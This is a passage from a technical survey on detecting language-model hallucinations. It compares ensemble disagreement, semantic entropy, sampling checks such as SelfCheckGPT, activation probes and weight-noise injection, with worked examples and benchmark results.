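The term L̄ − L_pool is the visible part. It equals the average KL divergence from the pool to its members, so it is zero if the members all agree. The term L_pool − E is the invisible part, which contains every error the models share. These errors can come from the limited capacity of networks of that size or from the same gaps in the training data. Mutual information and ordinary averaging of probabilities gave similar trends, so the choice of pool matters little.

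In Delphi, a family of public models with three training runs at each size, the average loss at 9.7 billion weights is 0.446 nats per byte of text. With an irreducible loss of 0.334, the reducible loss is 0.112. Pooling the three models lowers the loss by 0.0108. Three models show only about two thirds of the disagreement in an unlimited ensemble, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply this reduction by 3/2 and get 0.0162. About 14 percent of the reducible loss is therefore visible as disagreement.

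Invisible uncertainty is uncertainty that disagreement cannot reveal, though other methods still may. If every version of a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible birthdays, as in the first section's example, the versions agree, so all of the reducible loss is invisible. A detector based on entropy would still flag the answer.

### Larger models disagree less

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models, using web text collected in August 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. In some ensembles, the models differ only in their random seeds. Others combine different releases, training recipes, or neighboring generations such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The largest ensemble is a pair of DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each. The researchers also trained small models, with up to 170 million weights, that read and write single bytes.

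The table shows the families with separate training runs, from the smallest to the largest size. Pythia and DataDecide are collections of models released for research. C4 and Dolma are the texts used to train the DataDecide models.

| Family | Weights per model | Disagreement, nats per byte | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million → 405 million | 0.047 → 0.030 | 8.1% → 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 7 million → 1.3 billion | 0.038 → 0.021 | 5.3% → 11.8% |
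| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million → 1.3 billion | 0.027 → 0.020 | 9.5% → 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million → 9.7 billion | 0.031 → 0.016 | 9.3% → 14.4% |

Disagreement falls roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ lies between 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger shows 17 to 37 percent less disagreement. The reducible loss that disagreement misses falls faster, by 32 to 53 percent, so the share it captures rises with model size. Extrapolating to a trillion weights gives a share between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the model family, which means disagreement would still miss most of the reducible loss.

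These shares depend on E, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the fitted curves and the loss of the best available models to estimate that E is between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte. The visible share rises with size throughout this range. It would fall only if E were below about 0.2, which their fits do not support. The decline in disagreement does not depend on E.

Once their own models had been trained on about 25 bytes of text per weight, further training hardly changed the level of disagreement. If disagreement measured only how much data was missing, it should have kept falling.

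### The cost of a shared training history

Separate pretraining runs are the most expensive way to build an ensemble. A cheaper one is to train a single model for a while and then branch, continuing from the same checkpoint with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched their byte-level models at four points and compared the final disagreement with that of independent runs. If b is the amount of training before the branch and T the total, the lost share of disagreement is approximately

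lost share = 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

For a branch at 62.5 percent of training, (0.625)^0.445 is 0.811. This gives a lost share of 0.695, so about 30 percent of the disagreement remains.

| Training before the branch | Disagreement kept, from the formula | Disagreement kept, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 30% | 25–38% |

The measured ranges cover six model sizes and come from text not used to fit the formula. In the last row, the largest model kept the most disagreement, so even larger models may lose less of it.

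LoRA adapters lose more of the disagreement between independent runs than full models branched from a shared checkpoint do. The experimenters froze each model at 62.5 percent of training and trained two adapters on the rest of the data. The adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as full models branched from the same checkpoint, which implies about 8 to 15 percent of the disagreement between independent runs. Direct measurements gave 9 to 18 percent across five model sizes and three ranks. Raising the rank increased disagreement in the larger models but not in the smallest. The adapters also used a different optimizer setup from the full models, so low rank may not be the only cause of their lower disagreement.

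The adapters disagreed less than the full models, even though they had more left to learn. Pooling two adapters still gave a higher loss than one fully trained continuation.

The percentages from this experiment are hard to apply to ordinary fine-tuning. These adapters learned from more than a third of the pretraining data, while a typical adapter sees a few thousand examples of something else. The branching formula does not cover typical adapters either. It gives a loss of 86 percent when the models share all their training, although identical models cannot disagree at all. Typical adapters would probably stay even closer together on general text, but a high learning rate and many passes through a small dataset can push them apart. That disagreement would reflect how someone ran the fine-tuning, and there is no particular reason for it to match what independent pretraining runs disagree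 about.

Rewarding models for disagreeing does not solve the problem. In a further experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a branch for disagreeing with its parent. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the individual models got worse, which canceled 93 to 106 percent of the added benefit of pooling.

A detector can still work if adapters disagree only a little, however. If adapters showed exactly one tenth as much disagreement as independently pretrained models on every question, the questions would be ranked in the same order and the AUROC would be unchanged. The detector's performance depends more on whether adapters disagree on the same questions as independently pretrained models. The adapter experiment reports only averages over text, so it doesn't show whether they do.

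### Disagreement at individual tokens

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement within ensembles that do not rely on adapters shows where a model's predictions are poor. Since the true next-token probabilities are unknown, they measured how far each prediction diverged from that of a stronger model. They then tried to predict this divergence from the ensemble's disagreement, the entropy of a single model, and a probe of a single model's internal activations, adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues (2024).

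The table gives R² for the largest models in each family. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

| Models | Reference | Disagreement | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million weights | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
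| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Disagreement did best in all four families, but entropy was better at every size in the small byte-level models. The probe had only 1,152 training examples, so its poor results are weak evidence about probes trained on more data. R² measures numerical accuracy, whereas AUROC depends only on how well a score ranks tokens, so a score with a low R² can still have a high AUROC.

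The choice of reference may have inflated disagreement's results, most of all for Qwen, where the reference is a larger Qwen2.5 model and one of the two models in each pair is also a Qwen2.5 model. When the Qwen3 model's outputs differ from those typical of Qwen2.5, they will tend to differ from both its partner's and the reference's, whether or not they are wrong. Pythia's reference comes from a different developer, so this problem affects its results less, and disagreement's margin over entropy is smaller for Pythia than for the other three.

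Entropy is also a less reliable sign of ignorance in ordinary text than on factual questions. Many words could reasonably follow "She walked into the", so entropy is high even for an excellent model. A question about a birthday has one correct answer, which leaves little irreducible uncertainty apart from the wording, so high entropy over dates does indicate ignorance. Disagreement's advantage over entropy in web text may therefore be much smaller, or absent, on the questions researchers usually use to test confabulation detectors.

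All of these results concern average next-token loss, not false answers. In the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", only the date is a claim the model could have made up. Two models can disagree about phrasing and punctuation throughout a text but agree on every invented fact in it. An adapter pair that keeps a tenth of the overall disagreement might therefore keep most of the disagreement about facts, or almost none.

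### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that larger models may disagree less because each one acts like an ensemble. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that is sure of "3 July" and the other half produce one that is sure of "15 June". The mutual information between the model and the answer is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If we divide the models into groups of 100 and treat each group's average prediction as a single model, every group gives each date a probability close to one half, and the mutual information between the group and the answer drops to about 0.005 nats. Kirsch proves that it goes to zero as the groups grow, even though no individual model has learned anything.

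The proof applies to explicit ensembles of ensembles. It is only a hypothesis that a single wide network behaves internally like such an average, and the evidence for it comes from small networks and image models. When Kirsch widened simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, ten of them disagreed less with one another, while accuracy stayed about the same. In another test, ten masks that each selected part of one wide network's weights produced sub-networks that disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is suggestive, but the training objective pushed the masks to differ, which may account for some of the disagreement. Kirsch accepts that other mechanisms could explain the results.

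In the birthday example, the uncertainty now lies within each model rather than in disagreement between models. Each model splits its probability between two dates, which repeated sampling from one model would reveal. If large language models work this way, missing facts should show up as varied answers from a single model, which favors repeated sampling over weight-space methods.

Lower disagreement also does not necessarily ruin detection. In the digit experiment, ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at recognizing pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. But when explicit ensembles of ensembles were tested on photographs, detection of unfamiliar images slowly got worse as the groups grew.

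In the language-model measurements, as in Kirsch's work, disagreement shrinks with size, but the decline looks less like a collapse. At the rates Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found, a model a thousand times larger would still show 25 to 58 percent of the original disagreement. Larger language models also contain more knowledge, so part of the decline is appropriate. That explanation is less convincing for the digit experiment, where accuracy barely changed.

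### What separate training runs capture

Ensembles have often worked well as measures of uncertainty, even if they show only a small part of what a model has not learned. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation from frequentist statistics, where uncertainty means how much a result would vary if one collected the data again and retrained the model.

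They show that, with n training examples and under standard assumptions, the mutual information for a test question is approximately

I ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of answer k, and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of pₖ across repeated datasets. Doubling the data halves the mutual information. The bootstrap can estimate the same quantity without a posterior by retraining the model many times, randomly reweighting the training examples each time.

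The retrained models differ because of both the reweighted data and the random seed. Jain and Bates separate these contributions and point out that a deep ensemble varies only the seed. On three image tasks and the news-topic task AG News, reweighting the data contributed only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as changing the seed. The ensembles' mutual information was 83 to 94 percent of the seed contribution and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. Based on these figures, an ensemble captured very roughly 54 to 78 percent of the full bootstrap estimate.

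This is consistent with a visible share of 5 to 15 percent because the denominators differ. Jain and Bates assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which excludes any error due to limited capacity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues include that error in the total. An ensemble can therefore miss most of the model's error even if it captures most of the uncertainty that a posterior over the weights would show.

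The two studies are harder to reconcile on the effect of data. In the formula, uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n, but disagreement between the byte-level models hardly changed with more training text. The theory also assumes that enough data determine the weights, in which case every seed would lead to the same fit and the seed contribution would vanish. Instead, the seed contribution dominated in all four tasks, so those networks are probably far from the conditions under which the formula holds. Jain and Bates call these assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

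In another theory, disagreement between ensemble members measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and there are more features than training examples. They prove that the average of infinitely many such networks equals one infinitely wide network. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network. This variance is proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance only under special assumptions about the features.

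This equivalence does not fully hold in pretraining, where language models usually see many more tokens than they have weights. In the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of weights, though the gap narrowed with size. Adapters are closer to the case Dern and colleagues describe, since Laplace-LoRA trained about 6 million weights on fewer than 10,000 examples. If their result holds there, disagreement between adapters indicates how the answers would change with a larger adapter, not whether the pretraining text contained the fact.

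The frequentist result has the same limitation for fine-tuned models. In the AG News task, every network started from the same pretrained TinyBERT, a small language model with 14.5 million weights. Changing the seeds and reweighting the data affected only fine-tuning, so the comparison includes no variation from pretraining.

A direct test would start from several independently pretrained models, train a set of adapters on each, and give them all the same factual questions. If disagreement among adapters reflects gaps in pretraining, adapters trained on the same model should disagree most on the questions on which the pretrained models disagree. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi already provide the separate pretraining runs, but none of these studies made the comparison.

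## How do detectors that leave the weights alone work, and how well?

The two main alternatives to weight-space methods both use a single, fixed set of weights. One is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The other is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize wrong answers from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A posterior over weights is worth the extra computation only if it detects errors that these simpler methods miss.

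### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing. A language model judges whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "born on 3 July" entails "born in July" but also specifies the day.

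If n_c of the N sampled answers fall into group c, the estimate is

semantic entropy ≈ −Σ_c (n_c/N) ln(n_c/N)

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times.

| Meaning | Sampled wordings | Count | Contribution to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | "3 July" twice, "July 3" twice, "He was born on 3 July" once | 5 | 0.35 |
| 15 June | "15 June" twice, "June 15" once | 3 | 0.36 |
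| 1 January | "1 January" twice | 2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the contributions, 1.03 nats. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 1.75 nats, but it would give the same value for a model that always gave the correct date in six different wordings with the same counts. That model's semantic entropy would be zero.

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version adds up the model's probabilities for the different wordings in each group, then rescales the group totals to sum to one. It usually corrects for length by replacing each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

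Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of entropy. An estimate based on answer counts cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 birthdays, whose true entropy is 5.9 nats. This limit hardly affects detection, because 2.30 nats is already high enough to flag the answer. Chance agreement is a bigger problem, because the estimate is zero when all the samples match. If a model gives the same wrong date 80 percent of the time, all ten samples will show that date 11 percent of the time, and with only five samples this rises to 33 percent.

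The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a version of LLaMA 2 when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The entailment test put them in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain even though both answers were correct.

### SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore

Semantic entropy scores a question, not a particular answer, so all three dates in the example get the same score. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, scores the answer that the user actually sees by checking whether other samples contradict it. In one version, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, include in a benchmark of detectors, an entailment model compares each sentence of the answer with each of K samples:

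score = max_j (1/K) Σ_k P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

Taking the maximum means one badly contradicted sentence is enough to flag the whole answer. With the ten birthday samples and a perfect entailment model, "3 July" would score 0.5 because five samples contradict it, and "1 January" would score 0.8 because eight do. SelfCheckGPT can therefore rank different answers to the same question.

EigenScore measures how much the model's activations differ between sampled answers, instead of comparing the texts. For each answer, it averages the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector per answer. It then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, adds 0.001 to the diagonal and averages the logarithms of the singular values. If all the vectors are identical, every singular value is 0.001 and the score, with base-10 logarithms, is −3. The score rises as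 the vectors differ more and in more directions. EigenScore requires both repeated generation and access to activations, so it has the main practical drawbacks of sampling and of probes.

### The founding result

The main evidence for semantic entropy comes from the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar's group, OATML. The researchers tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. The models answered in sentences, without supporting text, and the researchers computed entropy from ten samples per question.

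Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy over exact wordings reached only 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning made a large difference. P(True), which reached 0.698, shows the model its own answer along with some alternatives and uses the probability it gives to the word "True". A probe trained on the model's final activations reached 0.687, and did worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

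Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and broke the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The procedure takes many model calls, since each claim requires several questions and each question several answers.

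### Getting by with fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples by treating the entropy as uncertain. The method is Bayesian, but its posterior is over the probabilities of the possible meanings, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose there are K possible meanings and c_j of the samples have meaning j. With a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, the posterior has parameters a_j = α + c_j, where α is a small constant. If A is the sum of the a_j and ψ is the digamma function, the expected entropy is

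ψ(A + 1) − Σⱼ (aⱼ/A) ψ(aⱼ + 1)

With K = 3 and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.78 nats if two samples agree and 0.47 if ten agree. Simple counting gives zero in both cases, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten that the model is certain.

The method also uses the probability of each sampled answer. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct wordings sampled so far. If the first sample has a probability of 0.95, the other meanings share at most 0.05, and with three meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.23 nats. The estimate can therefore be useful after just one sample. Because the number of meanings, K, is not known in advance, the method averages over several values of K, weighted by how often each occurred in a small separate dataset. The number of samples can also vary by question, with sampling stopped once the variance of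 the entropy estimate is low enough.

With this estimator, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59 percent as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports needing about 50 percent fewer samples on four question-answering datasets, but only when the number of samples is low to begin with. Its method uses a similar posterior and also steers the sampling. It finds the tokens that matter most to the meaning of an answer, replaces one with a likely alternative and has the model continue from there. This makes unusual answers appear too often, so the method weights each new answer by the probability of the replacement token.

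Both methods need token probabilities, and Sun and colleagues' method also requires the program to choose tokens for the model. Like the original method, neither can find stable errors. Ciosek and colleagues do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and they expect that an accurate model of epistemic uncertainty, which weight-space methods are meant to provide, would almost certainly improve detection.

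### Less variation in newer models?

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the 2024 tests. They used seven datasets and usually drew ten samples per question. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some datasets the method was no better than chance. A common reason was that all the samples fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero. Depending on the dataset, this happened for 39 to 99 percent of the questions that produced hallucinations.

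The grouping accounts for part of the result, though newer models may also repeat their errors. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were sufficiently similar, rather than testing for entailment. They also tried a graded measure that uses the similarities directly, without groups. On handwritten checks, where the task was to read off numbers, the grouped measure had an AUROC of 0.50 and the graded one 0.77. On summaries of financial texts with easily confused names, the figures were 0.49 and 0.75. The answers evidently varied, and the grouping probably merged some that differed only in an amount or a name.

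The graded measure was also hardly better than chance on two other datasets. It reached 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and 0.54 on a set of finance and law questions. A score based on token probabilities did much better, with 0.75 and 0.72. The model's answers to these questions varied too little in meaning to reveal the errors, but its wrong answers still had lower token probabilities. The datasets contain only 30 to 200 questions each, so the individual figures are imprecise.

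### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of activations called its hidden state, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether the model's answer is right or wrong. To get training data, researchers have the model answer many questions and save the hidden state at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over the whole answer. They label each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

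The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training fits the vector u and the number b. The probe is trained to find a direction in activation space along which wrong answers differ from right ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,097 trainable numbers, and scoring an answer takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for each token the model generates. Other probes use a small neural network instead of the linear formula.

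In principle, activations contain at least as much information as the model's output. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the final hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. In their example, a small Qwen2.5 model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

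The argument shows only that the information could be there. A probe must still be trained to detect it, and what the probe learns depends on the training labels. If all the wrong answers in the training set concern sports, the probe may learn to recognize questions about sports rather than wrong answers.

### Probes for correctness

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared a sparse probe with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The sparse probe used only some of the activations produced while the model answered a question and then judged its own answer. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

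| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The probe did best on all four models, which weakens an inference in the 2024 *Nature* paper. Farquhar and colleagues reasoned that a probe can detect every kind of error, while semantic entropy detects only errors where the model's answers vary. Because semantic entropy still did better than their probe, they suggested that these are the main kind of error. But their probe may have been a poor one. If a better probe beats semantic entropy, errors that the model repeats consistently could make up a larger share than they thought.

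Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, do not need correctness labels. Researchers compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions, divide the questions into high and low groups, and train a probe to predict which group a question belongs to. The trained probe can then estimate semantic entropy from one answer instead of ten. Because the labels come from the model's own samples, researchers can produce them for any new topic, even if nobody knows the right answers. However, the probe learns to imitate semantic entropy, including its low scores for wrong answers the model gives consistently.

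A probe can also score a text one token at a time, so it can flag an invented name in a long answer while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), using labels that mark individual names, dates and citations as real or invented. The biography method based on semantic entropy starts only after the text is complete.

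### A posterior over linear maps

Dakhmouche and colleagues also tried to make probing Bayesian. They start from the observation that a linear function can often predict a layer's activations from those of the layer before. For neuron i in layer l, they model the change y from one layer to the next as

y = w₀ + w · h + noise

where h contains the previous layer's activations and w has a Gaussian prior. They fit this regression twice, once on questions that the language model answered correctly and once on questions that it got wrong. For a new question, they compute how likely the observed change is under each version:

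ln [ p(y | h, correct) / p(y | h, wrong) ]

A sparse linear regression then combines these ratios from many neurons and layers into one score.

They trained this system on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tested it on 14,000 others. On Qwen3 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the model's own top probability. But a sparse regression on the raw activations, without any Bayesian model, also reached 0.83. On all four language models, the best Bayesian version beat the best non-Bayesian one by less than 0.001, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

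The posterior may have added so little because there was so much data. A Bayesian regression's predictive variance has one part for noise and another for uncertainty about w. The second part shrinks as examples accumulate, and with 100,000 of them it is probably tiny. More importantly, w belongs to a regression that imitates one of the language model's layers, not to the language model itself. Its posterior therefore describes how well the collected activations determine that regression, rather than which facts the pretraining data left uncertain.

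### Predicting what a larger model would know

Correctness labels exist only for questions with known answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, labeled ordinary text by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They reasoned that if a small model is uncertain about the next token and a much larger one is not, the small model lacks knowledge it could have had. If both are uncertain, several continuations are probably possible.

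In the main experiment, the small model was LLaMA 7B and the large one LLaMA 30B or 65B. The text came from Wikipedia articles too new to be in the training data. The researchers selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). They then trained a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict whether the large model's entropy was close to zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. Because of how the tokens were selected, the small model's entropy alone would be little help in predicting this.

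| Models, small and large | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament debates | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion weights | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

These figures are AUROCs for probes trained only on Wikipedia. A threshold on the small model's entropy reached 0.54 for the LLaMA models. A single model's activations therefore contain information about the source of its uncertainty. Bayesian methods try to get this information from disagreement between several models. Much of the information in the activations carries over to other kinds of text.

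The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers left out tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two ranges. When they included these tokens, the probe's accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair dropped from about 85 to about 75 percent.

The labels are also wrong for some facts where confabulation is most likely. If neither model knows an obscure birthday, both are uncertain, and the method treats the date as a token with several possible continuations. The probe then learns not to flag facts that are too rare for even the large model to know. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model's ignorance makes some labels wrong.

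They also tested a method that requires no training. A program takes one of the small model's likely next tokens, adds it to the text, and places the result before the original text as if it were a separate document. A model that lacks the relevant fact should readily copy the added token, whereas a model that has learned that several continuations are possible should mostly ignore it. This idea resembles mutual information, which measures how much there is to learn from being told the answer. The AUROC was 0.61 to 0.71 for pairs of LLaMA models, but the method failed with Pythia, where the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54.

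### New topics and datasets

Evidence on how well probes transfer is mixed, partly because the studies test different things. The probe in the *Nature* paper did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. The AUROC of the probes trained on Wikipedia fell by 0.05 to 0.20 on other texts, but those probes predicted a larger model's confidence, not whether an answer was true. Dakhmouche and colleagues don't report how well a probe trained on other questions works on TriviaQA.

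Sampling has an advantage here because it has no training set for a new question to differ from. Someone must still choose settings such as the temperature and the threshold for raising an alarm, and the best threshold can vary by topic. A probe that works well on familiar questions may do much worse than sampling on a new subject, and the user might not notice without labeling new answers.

### Sampling and probes in one benchmark

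Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, questions and rules for judging answers differ. *OpenHalDet*, released by Li and colleagues in June 2026, applies 16 detectors to the same answers. It uses 17 datasets of factual questions, summaries, mathematics, code and several other tasks, and four models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 to 14 billion weights. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct. All the sampling methods used the same five samples per question, and the probes were trained on 60 percent of each dataset. The benchmark includes no weight-space methods.

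The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer was under the model, averaged over tokens, and needs no extra samples. SAPLMA and MIND are probes that use small neural networks. SAPLMA uses the activations from one layer, and MIND combines the last token's activations with the average activations over the answer. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

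| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average of all 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.58–0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.83–0.92 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.62–0.70 |
| EigenScore | 0.73–0.80 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.65–0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.73–0.78 |
| MIND | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.76 |

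The two probes have the highest averages. Their lead is large on TruthfulQA but small on TriviaQA, where SelfCheckGPT was marginally the best of these methods for Llama 3.1 8B. The large lead on TruthfulQA fits how the methods work, because a model tends to repeat a learned misconception across samples, and sampling misses such repeated errors. A probe can learn from labeled examples what questions about misconceptions look like, although this does not necessarily help it recognize unfamiliar misconceptions. TruthfulQA is also small, with 154 test answers for the 3-billion-weight Llama model, for which SAPLMA's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.82.

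Access to activations is not enough. CCS, a probe that learns from pairs of contrasting statements without correctness labels, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60. ICR Probe, which does train on correctness labels, scored at most 0.61. Sampling also beat the probes in some comparisons. On news summaries by the 3-billion-weight Llama model, for example, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70 and the best probe 0.62.

There is some reason to doubt semantic entropy's poor result. SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and did far better on TriviaQA, so the samples contained information that the entropy estimate did not use. Dakhmouche and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and got 0.83, whereas Li and colleagues got 0.71. Li and colleagues used half as many samples as the *Nature* paper and a different entailment model. They also weighted each sample by its probability, and they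 describe no correction for length. Without such a correction, an answer whose log-probability is 10 lower than another's, perhaps only because it is longer, would get about 1/22,000 of the weight. A single short answer could then outweigh all the others and make the entropy nearly zero even when the samples disagree.

The benchmark favors probes in another way, since each one was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. It therefore does not measure how well probes transfer to other datasets. Its version of semantic entropy probes was also trained on correctness labels, so the results do not show how well a probe can imitate semantic entropy. Li and colleagues reverse any score that ranks the test answers the wrong way around, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5 and weak detectors look slightly better than they are.

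### Extra answers or labeled data

Sampling adds computing time to every question. When Li and colleagues tested the 3-billion-weight Llama model, the five additional samples together averaged 224 tokens per question. Processing up to 100 questions took 444 seconds with semantic entropy, 441 with SelfCheckGPT and under 5 with either SAPLMA or perplexity. The exact times depend on the hardware and on how well the software runs samples in parallel, but a roughly hundredfold difference is unlikely to disappear.

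Most of the work in using a probe comes before it runs, when researchers collect and label answers. The same measurements, which used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, give a rough idea of how many labels a probe needs. With about 60 examples per dataset left for training, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.73 on the same datasets when it trained on all the available data. SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labels, reached 0.77 on the small samples. The small-sample figures are very imprecise because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but the drop for SAPLMA is large. Judging by the size of its test set, TruthfulQA provided roughly 460 training examples, which were enough for an AUROC of 0.75 or more. Labels cost much more for medical or legal questions that only an expert can check than for trivia with known answers.

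The choice of detector often depends on how much access someone has to the model. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually provide the text of the answers and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Outside users can therefore sample from the model but cannot train a probe on its activations or vary its weights, while the company can do all three.

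## Does perturbing a pretrained model without retraining improve detection?

Adapters vary only what a model learned in fine-tuning, but most of its facts come from pretraining. Adding random noise to the pretrained network itself avoids this limitation and requires no training. Each draw of the noise gives a slightly different version of the whole model. The main test of this idea for detecting false answers is *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026), which argues that sampling tokens from a single model is a poor way to find hallucinations because it leaves out uncertainty about the model itself.

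### Random offsets in place of perturbed biases

Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies its input x by a matrix W and may add a bias vector b. Adding a random vector ε to the resulting activations gives

(Wx + b) + ε = Wx + (b + ε)

This is exactly what the network would compute if its biases were b + ε, so a program can run a new version of the network without changing its stored parameters. Many current models have no biases in their MLPs, so for them b is zero. All versions share the same matrices and can run in one batch, so they take about as much compute as ordinary repeated sampling.

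Liu and colleagues draw each entry of ε from a uniform distribution between zero and a maximum α. They draw a new ε for each answer and keep it fixed throughout, so that each answer comes from a single setting of the weights, as the Bayesian view requires.

They also use the same ε in every layer they perturb. One effect is stronger noise. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that passes through the network. If 16 layers each added an independent offset to that sum, the offsets would partly cancel, and their total would be about four times as large as one offset. With identical offsets, the total would be 16 times as large, ignoring how later layers transform it.

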